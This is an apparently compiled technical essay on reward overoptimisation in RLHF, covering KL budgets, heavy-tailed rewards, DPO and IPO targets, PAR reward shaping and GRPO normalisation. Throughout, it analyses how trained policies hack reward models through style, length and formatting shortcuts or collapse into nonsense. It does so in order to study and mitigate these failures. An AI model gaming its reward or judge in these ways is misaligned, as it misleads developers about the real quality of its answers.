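*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. It used GPT-4's win rates as the gold score, so any bias toward length in GPT-4's judgments counted as quality. It also found that small models, and models with a small KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length, which complicates the case for a small scale ratio. A small budget limits how far the policy moves, but length may account for a larger share of the movement.

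Researchers often speak of a KL budget in this way, as an amount of divergence to spend, and the right budget depends on how good the judge is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie it to the number of comparisons behind the proxy. In their model, answers have normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a fraction f of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in quality is at most

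σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2fM) } )

A larger budget improves quality up to the crossover. Beyond that, the data contain no more information about which answers are good, so further movement can only follow the proxy's mistakes. Because of the logarithm, extra data raise the ceiling slowly. With f = 1, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about a tenth.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the best gold score each proxy could achieve. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M without the square root fitted equally well. They simulated the effect of training by selecting or reweighting 8,192 stored answers per prompt, and did not train any policies. The simulation represents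 the optimum fairly well, but it poorly represents how a training run reaches it.

All of these curves measure the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. If the source prefers padded answers, a perfect proxy will also score them higher, and the gold score will go up as the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. More comparisons from the same annotators reduce random error but don't reduce the annotators' style bias.

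Retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers deals with drift more directly. The fitted curve from 2022 implies that splitting a run into k rounds, with fresh labels for each, improves the final gold score by b × d × log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this and found that overoptimisation shrank, with improvement levelling off after about three rounds.

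### Rare answers with enormous rewards

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy near answers that the judge can assess reliably. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

For example, suppose the reference policy's answers score above s with probability 1/s³. A new policy could match the reference 99% of the time and give answers scoring above 100 the other 1%. That adds at least about 1 to the average reward, for a KL of 0.08. Giving answers scoring above 10,000 just 0.01% of the time adds at least as much reward, for a KL of only 0.002. By giving even higher-scoring answers even more rarely, the policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL, while its typical answer is no better than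 before. With an exponential tail, where scores above s have probability exp(−s), the KLs of these two policies would be 0.94 and 1.0, so using rarer, higher-scoring answers doesn't reduce the KL.

This danger does not arise when the reward is c for a win and 0 for a loss, because no answer can score above c. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. The danger can arise with raw reward-model scores, which have no upper limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which limits how much reward a policy can get from the tail of the reward distribution under somewhat milder assumptions about how heavy that tail is.

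Current reward models may not need this. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences, both random text and text from Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring strings with an adversarial attack method. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible text, so a stronger one could still find a string that scores higher.

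The paper also proves that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero makes quality grow without limit. A style-biased judge violates the independence condition, because its errors in favour of an answer depend on features that a bad answer can have as easily as a good one. Even an unbiased judge can violate it, as in the paper's example of a reward that is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, with errors averaging zero. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and strong optimisation brings average quality back to mediocre. A bounded reward therefore removes one way of failing, but the decline in the three-answer example happens with every reward between 0 and c.

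### When the reward is too small

So far, a low scale ratio has looked like the cautious choice. It also has a cost in time. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of the reward across the answers that a policy is likely to give to one prompt. If those answers all score about the same, the gradient is close to zero and the policy barely moves, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. They proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

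(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c². With everything else fixed and no group normalisation, halving the win reward cuts the variance to a quarter and raises this minimum time by about 60%.

Raising c magnifies differences in expected reward and random variation by the same factor, but it cannot create differences that the judge does not detect. In the three-answer example, the expected rewards have a variance of 0.026c² under the reference policy. The reward from a single comparison has a variance of about 0.25c², so roughly nine-tenths of the variation in the raw rewards is due to chance.

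In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, against several reward models. They used a stronger reward model's scores as the true reward. One of the reward models they built was perfectly accurate but had little separation between its scores (a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the ordinary ones). Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself did.

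After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. These correlations cover only a few reward models, including one designed to demonstrate the effect. The team also put all the reward models on a common scale first, so the experiment is evidence about how a judge's ability to separate answers affects training. The claim about c itself depends on the theorem.

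High reward variance is not an advantage when the judge is inaccurate. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise with that score. In the main experiment, policies trained on imperfect reward models also levelled off sooner than those trained on the true reward, and some could begin to decline. With a style-biased judge, a larger win reward speeds up the early improvement and makes performance peak sooner, so the developer has less time to notice the peak.

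### Stopping early

If a run at a scale ratio of 50 would end badly, one option is to stop it long before the end. Under natural policy gradient, an idealised method, stopping early is exactly equivalent to using a smaller scale ratio. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that each step of this method maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Each step therefore multiplies an answer's probability by exp(η × expected reward), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 (*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, 2026).

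With a fixed opponent, T such steps multiply together to give a factor of exp(ηT × c × p(y)). The resulting policy is the best one for a scale ratio of ηTc, even though training has no KL penalty. With η = 1 and c = 1, eight steps would bring the three-answer policy almost exactly to its peak share of good answers, and fifty steps would reduce that share to 11%. Doubling the win reward would halve the number of steps needed to reach the peak.

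Adding a penalty changes the speed and the destination, but the route stays the same. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) works out a close relative of this case, in which the remaining distance to the optimum shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step. The same algebra with a KL penalty gives, after T steps, an effective scale ratio of

(c/β) × ( 1 − (1 − ηβ)^T )

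For c = 1, β = 0.1 and η = 1, this is 1 after one step and 1.9 after two, passes 7.7 at about the fourteenth step, and levels off at 10. The run moves through the same policies as a run without a penalty, but more slowly, and never goes beyond the policy for a ratio of 10.

Real training runs behave somewhat like this. When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score at a given KL stayed the same, and the penalty only made the score settle earlier. They compared this to early stopping but warned that the result might be sensitive to other training settings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also reports that, across several penalty strengths, the gold score rose consistently only while the policy stayed close to its starting point.

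The equivalence is incomplete, though. In the same experiments, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score at a given KL, but not a higher gold score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reasonably infers that the penalised runs had learned different policies. Some of the extra proxy score could well come from style.

Ordinary policy gradient also takes a different route from the idealised version, which Razin and colleagues call impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. In the ordinary method, an answer's update depends on how often the policy gives it. If each of the three kinds of answer had its own adjustable score (its log-probability up to a constant), the scores would initially move at these rates, with c = 1:

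| Answer | Natural policy gradient | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Good plain | +0.14 | +0.042 |
| Bad plain | −0.16 | −0.080 |
| Bad styled | +0.19 | +0.038 |

Under the ordinary method, good answers initially gain slightly faster than styled ones, despite winning less often, because the policy produces them more often. A short run therefore amplifies answers that are already common. This helps in this example, but it would hurt if styled answers were more common or the best answers were rare. In those cases, a KL penalty with a longer run would be a better way to get the same overall strength.

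Some differences between training runs don't depend on how far the runs go. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that policies often hack a reward by finding sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer greatly changes its score. In one run, a small Qwen model learned school mathematics from a language-model judge, and the true reward collapsed just as the gradient suddenly grew. Penalising large gradients prevented the collapse and gave better results than a KL penalty across their experiments.

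Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, in which the developer periodically makes the current policy the new reference policy. In theory, the scale ratios of successive rounds add, so three completed rounds at a ratio of 5 have the same optimum as one run at 15. In the experiments, resets moved the policy to regions that were flatter and where the reward was more accurate.

A penalised run can also continue for longer than planned without drifting far past its target, whereas an unpenalised run has to stop at the right moment. That moment changes whenever the developer changes the learning rate, the win reward or the mix of prompts, and the developer can't identify it from the training reward. In the three-answer example, the average win rate is still rising when the share of good answers starts to fall.

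## Choosing the form of the reward: win or loss, probability, or score

Raising the win reward widens every gap in reward by the same factor, so it cannot change how much style counts relative to quality, but changing the form of the reward can. The developer can reward an answer with a fixed amount for a win, its estimated probability of winning, or its Bradley-Terry score, which is the log-odds of winning up to a constant. On average, all three forms rank the answers in the same order, but the sizes of the gaps between answers differ, and this affects what the policy learns.

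### The same preferences in different units

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a plain one, a better one that is just as plain, and a styled copy of the plain one. When the judge compares each answer with the plain one, the better answer wins 65% of the time and the styled copy wins 90%. The 90% figure is realistic because the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred lists about that often. The table adds a more extreme style feature that wins 99%.

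| Difference from the plain answer | Win rate | Win rate above one half | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better content | 65% | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Style feature | 90% | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Stronger style feature | 99% | 0.49 | 4.60 |

If the reward is the win probability minus one half, the 90% style feature counts 2.7 times as much as the better content. If the reward is the log-odds, it counts 3.5 times as much. For the 99% feature, the ratios are 3.3 with probability and 7.4 with log-odds. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no feature can lead the plain answer by more than 0.50, whereas log-odds have no upper limit.

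These ratios carry over to the policy. Suppose the developer sets the scale ratio c/β so that training doubles the odds of the better answer relative to the plain one. Training then multiplies the odds of the 90% styled copy by 6 if the reward is the probability, and by 12 if it is the score. For the 99% feature, the factors are about 10 and 170. Changing c/β strengthens or weakens both effects together.

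A win-or-loss reward equals the win probability on average, so both rewards favor the same policy, but the win-or-loss reward is much noisier. At a 65% win rate, a single verdict has a standard deviation of 0.48, more than three times the better answer's lead of 0.15 over an even chance. Averaging about 40 comparisons reduces the standard error to half that lead. If the judge reports an accurate probability, the developer can use it directly and avoid this noise.

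Taking a majority vote over repeated readings also reduces the noise, but it changes the form of the reward again. If the judge's verdict on each pair varies between readings, the vote turns both a 65% preference for better content and a 90% preference for styling into near-certain wins. Better content and styling then earn the same reward, and an answer with both earns nothing extra. If the judge gives the same verdict on a pair every time but prefers the better answer in only 65 pairs out of 100, the vote changes nothing.

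Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, express the choice of form in one formula. Training maximises

average of Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed set of opponents, and Ψ is any function that never decreases as the win probability rises. Setting Ψ(p) = p rewards the probability of winning. Setting Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) rewards the score, provided that the Bradley-Terry model holds. With Ψ(p) = p the best policy has an explicit formula, which *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses to separate the influence of the opponents from that of the reference policy.

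Azar and colleagues object to using log-odds as the reward because a tiny improvement near certainty counts as much as a large one near an even match. Raising the win probability from 99% to 99.3% adds about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. The score therefore rewards answers for winning consistently, and judges may be most consistent about features that are easy to see, such as bulleted lists. Noticing a weak argument takes knowledge and attention, so verdicts on arguments will probably be more mixed.

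This won't hold for every judge or every kind of prompt, since some errors are obvious. If the better answer won 99% of the time and the styled copy 65%, the score would favour quality over style by 7.4 to 1, and the developer would have good reason to prefer the score. The developer can find out which case applies by measuring matched pairs before training.

### What β does in training on stored pairs

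DPO has no separate reward, so its users don't explicitly choose a form. But Azar and colleagues proved that DPO has the same optimum as the log-odds form when the Bradley-Terry model holds. To see the consequences for style, define the gap as the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the winner relative to the loser:

gap = log(π(winner)/π(loser)) − log(π₀(winner)/π₀(loser))

If one answer wins a share p of many comparisons with the same alternative, the DPO loss is smallest when β × gap = log(p/(1 − p)), where the gap is the increase in that answer's log-odds relative to the alternative. With β at 1, the odds of the styled copy relative to the plain answer rise 9-fold, and those of the better answer rise 1.9-fold. Halving β squares both factors, to 81 and 3.4. Changing β therefore changes the size of both effects, but style still raises the log-odds 3.5 times as much as quality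 does.

Lambert considers β crucial for balancing reward against over-optimisation. He writes that β is in many ways easier to tune than the penalty in online reinforcement learning, but that the best value depends on the model and the data.

Stored datasets rarely contain many comparisons of the same two answers. When a pair has only one verdict, the recorded preference is 100% and its log-odds are infinite. No finite gap minimises the loss on that pair, and the ideal policy never gives the losing answer, whatever β is. Azar and colleagues note that a true preference of 80% can easily appear unanimous in a few comparisons. Three comparisons will all favour the stronger answer about half the time.

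Real runs don't reach this extreme. The weight that Rafailov and colleagues give each pair falls to 1% when β × gap reaches 4.6, and developers stop training long before the gap becomes very large. The network also fits thousands of pairs with the same parameters, so the learned reward for a feature settles at a finite level if responses with that feature win some pairs and lose others, but has no such limit if the feature appears only in winners.

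According to Azar and colleagues, a separate reward model offers some protection from this because developers regularise it and its scores stay finite even when the recorded preferences are unanimous. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

### IPO and its fixed target

Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) as an alternative, which uses Ψ(p) = p. The loss on a stored pair is proportional to

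( gap − 1/(2β) )²

The target of 1/(2β) comes from counting each pair in both orders. The target would be 1/β with the winner first and 0 with the loser first, and 1/(2β) is halfway between. When β is 0.1, the target is 5, so training raises the winner's odds against the loser by a factor of about 148 and then reduces the gap if it exceeds the target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the squared term discourages the policy's log-ratios from moving far from those of the reference policy.

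If the styled copy wins 90% of its comparisons with the plain answer, the loss averages targets of +5 and −5, and the gap settles at 4.0. For the better answer, which wins 65%, the gap settles at 1.5. The ratio is again 2.7, because with only two answers the gap is (p − 0.5)/β. IPO therefore reduces the advantage style gets from consistency but does not remove the style bias in the verdicts.

Azar and colleagues consider two equally likely answers, one of which always wins. Under IPO, the ideal policy gives the winner 62% of the time when β is 1 and 99% of the time when β is 0.1. Under DPO, it gives the winner 100% of the time at any β. They also simulated three answers with one recorded verdict per pair. At every β they tried, DPO converged on the answer that had won both its comparisons, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. These were toy problems with three parameters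 and no language model, so they confirm the algebra but do not show how much the difference matters in a real training run.

Another weakness of IPO is that it controls the ratio between the winner's and loser's probabilities but not either probability by itself, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. DPO has the same weakness. If both answers start at 10%, a policy that gives the winner 1% of the time and the loser 0.007% of the time meets IPO's target gap of 5 almost exactly, even though both answers have become much less likely. The remaining 99% can go to answers that appear in no stored pair, including ones in a style that no judge has assessed.

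### When style gives away the winner

Stored pairs can make style nearly unanimous even without a biased judge. In a method called delta learning, a larger model writes one answer, a smaller model from the same family writes the other, and the developer records the larger model's answer as the winner. This avoids the cost of a judge, but each model has habits of its own. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derived how well a single style feature predicts the recorded winner:

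accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × | share of the larger model's answers with the feature − share of the smaller model's |

If the larger model uses headings in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 20%, choosing the answer with headings, and flipping a coin when both or neither have them, identifies the winner 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure. Dataset-wide averages can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one for mathematics and fewer for code, their overall shares may be equal, but the policy can distinguish the two kinds of prompt and learn a separate shortcut for each.

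Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset built for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Several models had written the answers, and a language-model judge had ranked them. The team replaced these answers with ones from a single pair of models and ran 1,000 steps of DPO. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairs. The team had tuned β and the learning rate on other benchmarks, so a poor choice of β is unlikely to explain the difference.

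The single-pair data were easier to learn, which fits the idea of a shortcut. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which DPO's implicit reward is higher for the recorded winner, differed by about 27% between the two kinds of data. Length probably explains some of the difference. The longer answer won in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B and in 87% of pairs from two Gemma 2 models, compared with 55% in the original data.

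But the OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias (44% and 48%) and still gave poor results. On school mathematics problems, the team trained a classifier only on formatting, such as bold type and hash marks. It ranked a random winner above a random loser 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% of the time for another pair of models. On such data, DPO can keep lowering its loss by exaggerating the formatting, without teaching the model anything about correct mathematics.

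Curci and colleagues then drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, so that the winning answer did not always show the same model's habits. The average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B. A third model improved slightly, and Mistral 7B did not improve on average. All these results remained well below those with the judge's rankings.

The evidence that style caused the failure is indirect, because nobody removed the formatting differences and retrained. The single-pair data also differed from the original data in who wrote the answers and how the winners were chosen. Still, a developer can run the same kind of classifier on a stored dataset in minutes. If formatting alone predicts the winner far better than chance, the choice of β won't matter much until the data are fixed.

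### Turning scores into probabilities

A developer with a reward model can convert its scores into win probabilities before training on them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference as Reward (PAR). The reward for an answer is

σ( score of the policy's answer − score of a reference answer )

where the reference answer comes from the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the reward model's predicted probability that the policy's answer wins. By default, PAR averages it over ten reference answers to each prompt.

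Their main experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and about 33,000 examples from a public preference dataset. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers and trained a reward model whose rankings matched about 70% of held-out preferences. They then used PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to train the policy for one pass through the prompts. PPO limits the size of each update and uses a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. To track quality, they had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the policy's answers with the starting model's, showing it each pair in both orders.

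Sweeps run before the PAR tests used the raw score. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward-model score but improved the win rate. Capping the score had a similar effect, and lower caps helped more. Answers thus improved when training limited the pursuit of high scores, either by restricting how far the policy moved or by capping the reward.

They then compared several ways of transforming the score. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the starting model as the opponent, and on MT-Bench, scored from 0 to 10. DeepSeek-V3 was the judge for both.

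| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Score standardised by its running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.5 |
| Log of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
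| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

The policy trained on the raw score had collapsed. When asked for slides about microchips in aerospace, one such policy produced a meaningless string of technical and cosmic vocabulary. The table is strong evidence that a well-chosen transformation can prevent collapse, but weaker evidence that it reduces the milder padding most developers worry about. PAR's answers were also 34% longer than the starting model's, and the length-controlled win rate only partly shows whether the extra words were useful.

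The clipped score failed completely, so bounding the reward was not enough on its own. The bounds probably helped little because they moved with the running mean. As the policy produced higher-scoring answers, the mean rose, so even higher scores could earn more reward. PAR instead compares every answer with the reference policy's answers, which don't change during training.

Centring the reward by subtracting a reference score also starts the policy near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Without centring, scores of 5 and 6 would become 0.993 and 0.998, leaving almost nothing to learn from. In the experiments, a single reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, and the uncentred sigmoid did much worse.

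The reward model's predicted win probabilities tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8 but became less reliable above that, which is a reason to flatten the top of the reward scale. If the reward is the raw score, raising the win probability from 80% to 95% adds slightly more reward than raising it from 50% to 80% (1.56 against 1.39). If the reward is the probability itself, it adds half as much (0.15 against 0.30), so less of the reward depends on the range where the reward model is least reliable.

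Part of PAR's advantage may come from scale, however. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 0.25, so a 1-point lead in the raw score becomes at most a quarter of a point under PAR. With the same KL penalty of 0.005, PAR therefore trains at a lower effective scale ratio, even where the curve is almost straight. In the sweep, a stronger penalty also helped training on the raw score. A clean test of form would retune the KL penalty for each reward and compare policies at an equal distance from the reference policy.

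The benchmark results also come from checkpoints saved after one full pass, when training on the raw score had already made the model worse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that performance stays high for longer, so stopping at the wrong time does less harm. When they extended training to two passes, the win rate held up with PAR but declined with the rescaled score.

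A second set of experiments covered four models and several training algorithms on a different dataset. With PPO, training on the raw score reduced Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero and also caused Llama3.1-8B to collapse, while PAR remained stable on both. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. Two members of the team checked 200 comparisons involving PAR by hand and preferred the trained policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of them, close to the language-model judge's 68.5%.

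PAR made less difference with GRPO. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under the raw score fell from about 0.68 to 0.52, while under PAR it fell less, to about 0.62. DPO reached about 0.74 on the same data. For Qwen3-4B, the raw score finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues suggest that large rewards mainly harm PPO by destabilising its critic, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which removes much of the difference in scale between a raw score and a probability. The most dramatic results in the PPO table may therefore be a poor guide to a GRPO run.

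The sigmoid gives the reward model's win probability only if the scores are log-odds, and some training recipes produce scores that aren't. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) subtracted a margin from the winner's lead inside the reward model's loss, so the model had to separate the answers further. This widened the gaps between scores but raised accuracy by only about one point. Scores from such a model would overstate the win probabilities, and the sigmoid would flatten out sooner.

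Neither a sigmoid nor a cap separates style from quality. In the three-answer example, suppose the developer caps the log-odds at 2.0. The styled copy still earns 3.2 times as much reward as the better answer. An answer that is both styled and better has log-odds of 2.82 if the two effects add up, but it earns the same 2.0 as the styled copy, so improving the content adds no reward once the policy has added the styling. The sigmoid reduces the incentive to improve styled answers but doesn't remove it. Better content raises a plain answer's win probability from 50% to 65%, but a styled answer's only from 90% to 94%.

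### The effect of the anchor

How quickly the probability flattens out depends on the answer the policy has to beat. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) studied this choice at ByteDance in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. In their method, Pairwise-RL, a language model compares the policy's answer with a stored anchor answer in both orders, and the reward is the average probability that the policy's answer is better. An answer identical to the anchor gets a reward of exactly 0.5.

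They argue that the flattening is useful because it shifts effort between prompts. A small improvement in score changes the reward most when the two answers are evenly matched. At a 90% win rate, the same improvement changes the reward about a third as much, and at 99% a twenty-fifth as much. Prompts on which the policy already beats the anchor easily therefore have less influence, and the policy gains less from exploiting the judge on them. The curve is just as flat at the bottom, so the policy also learns little from an anchor it almost never beats.

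On a 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on the company's internal tests, against 50.9 for ordinary PPO. On public benchmarks it gained 4.0 points on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, and 2.4 on instruction following, but lost 1.5 on a coding test. Xu and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains mainly to reduced reward hacking, but they didn't measure it directly. Their method also used a more accurate reward model (69.5% against 65.8% on in-house data), so the results don't isolate the effect of the reward's form. With β at 0.001 and a reward of at most 1, the scale ratio could reach 1,000, and the KL penalty did little to keep the policy close to the reference model.

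On a smaller model, the team varied the anchor. They sampled n answers to each prompt from the starting model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest:

| Anchor | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Better anchors helped up to about n = 30. Xu and colleagues suspect that beyond that point, the highest-scoring answers were ones the reward model had overrated. Using the worst of five answers as the anchor worked better than using a single random answer. They attribute this to consistency, since random anchors are good on some prompts and bad on others, which changes what the same win probability means from prompt to prompt. Neighbouring settings differ by only a few tenths of a point, so the exact best value of n is uncertain.

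The anchor's style also affects how much the policy gains from style. If the anchor in the three-answer example is styled like the styled copy, improving the content of a styled answer raises its win probability from 50% to 65%, the full 15 points. But a styled anchor makes the bias worse for a policy that still writes plainly. Adding the styling raises its win probability from 10% to 50%, while improving the content raises it to only 17%, so styling adds 5.6 times as much as better content does, instead of 2.7 times. A developer who picks anchors with a style-biased reward model will tend to get styled ones, and should compare them with the policy's own answers before training.

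## When normalisation cancels the reward scale, and when it does not

Doubling the win reward in a GRPO run often changes nothing, because GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt before using them, which removes the reward scale c. Whether c has any effect depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into advantages, where it applies the KL penalty, and what else the developer adds to the reward.

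### Why a common multiplier cancels

For a group of answers to one prompt, group normalisation sets

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose one answer in four wins and c is 1. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The winner's advantage is 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each loser's is −0.58. With c = 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, to 0.5 and 0.87, so the winner's advantage is still 1.73. Adding a constant to every reward also has no effect, because subtracting the mean removes it.

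*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. The mean lies halfway between the two rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the advantages are always +1 and −1. Win probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 produce the same update as 0.99 and 0.01. The developer can therefore reward either the probability or the score with the same result, since both rank the answers in the same order. In larger groups, this choice still affects how the answers are spaced relative to each other.

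### The effective KL penalty

GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss separately, so normalising the rewards doesn't rescale β. For a large group with mean m and standard deviation s, both treated as fixed, the objective is

E[(r − m)/s] − β × KL = (1/s) × ( E[r] − m − βs × KL )

The factor 1/s and the constant m don't affect where the maximum lies, so the best policy is the one for the original reward with a KL coefficient of β × s. A smaller s makes the normalised rewards larger relative to the KL penalty, which is why the effective coefficient shrinks with s.

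If a win earns a reward of c, the deviation s is proportional to c, so c cancels in the effective scale ratio c/(βs).

A result in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) is consistent with this. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and β is large, the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimal one is about p(1 − p)/(2β²) with raw rewards and 1/(2β²) with normalised ones. Replacing β with βs in the first expression gives the second, because s² = p(1 − p). Normalisation multiplies this divergence by 4 on a prompt that the policy wins half the time, and by about 21 on one that it wins 5% of the time.

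In the three-answer example, the reference policy wins 46% of its comparisons, so a win-or-loss reward with c = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.5. With β at 0.1, group normalisation raises the scale ratio from 10 to about 20, which lowers the share of good answers at the optimum from 46% to 36%. Doubling β would undo this, but changing c would not.

Noise in the verdicts also contributes to the deviation. If the judge compared each answer ten times and the developer used the average as the reward, the deviation would start at about 0.22 and the scale ratio at about 46. As the policy settled on one kind of answer, the ratio would rise to about 66. More reliable rewards therefore make training optimise more strongly for reward under group normalisation, and a developer who adds comparisons would need to raise β to compensate.

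The deviation changes with the policy, so the run has no single effective coefficient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that with a 0-or-1 reward and up-to-date deviations, training maximises 2 × arcsin(√p) for each prompt rather than the win rate p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when the policy wins half the time and 4.6 when it wins 5% or 95% of the time. Prompts that the policy nearly always wins or loses therefore get extra weight.

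The size of the win reward still affects training if the developer subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before normalising. The deviation then divides both terms, so within a prompt their ratio is still c/β. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* treats this order as a flaw, because the weight on the penalty varies between prompts and over training. But it also lets a developer use c/β to control how far the policy moves.

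### Small differences with full-sized advantages

For example, two prompts might have three answers each. On the first, the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1 because the answers are wrong, partly right and right. On the second, all three answers are equally good, and the rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 differ only because some answers contain more bold type. The standard deviations are 0.41 and 0.041, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 for both prompts, and training pushes the policy as strongly towards bold type as towards the right answer.

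Enlarging small reward differences is a particular problem when the judge has a style bias. Remeli and Hardt found that judges relied on superficial cues when both answers were right or both were wrong. Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong will often have a small spread in reward, which group normalisation enlarges. A judge that grades answers one at a time may also give nearly all of them the same score, so the differences that normalisation enlarges are mostly noise and style.

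When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, the danger is that trivial differences receive advantages of ordinary size. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, warn that advantages explode in this case, but with G answers no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 2.6 for a group of eight.

A single win-or-loss verdict per answer limits this danger, because any two rewards in a group are either equal or c apart. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Otherwise, in a group of eight, the standard deviation ranges from 0.33c, when one answer wins or one loses, to 0.5c, when the group splits evenly. The multiplier from normalisation therefore varies by at most a factor of about 1.5 between these groups. It varies far more when the rewards are predicted probabilities, averaged verdicts or reward-model scores.

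### Alternatives to the group's standard deviation

The simplest change is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does this to avoid giving too much weight to very easy or very hard prompts. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean of the other answers' rewards from each reward, which gives the same advantages multiplied by G/(G − 1). With both methods, doubling c doubles every advantage, and c/β keeps its original meaning.

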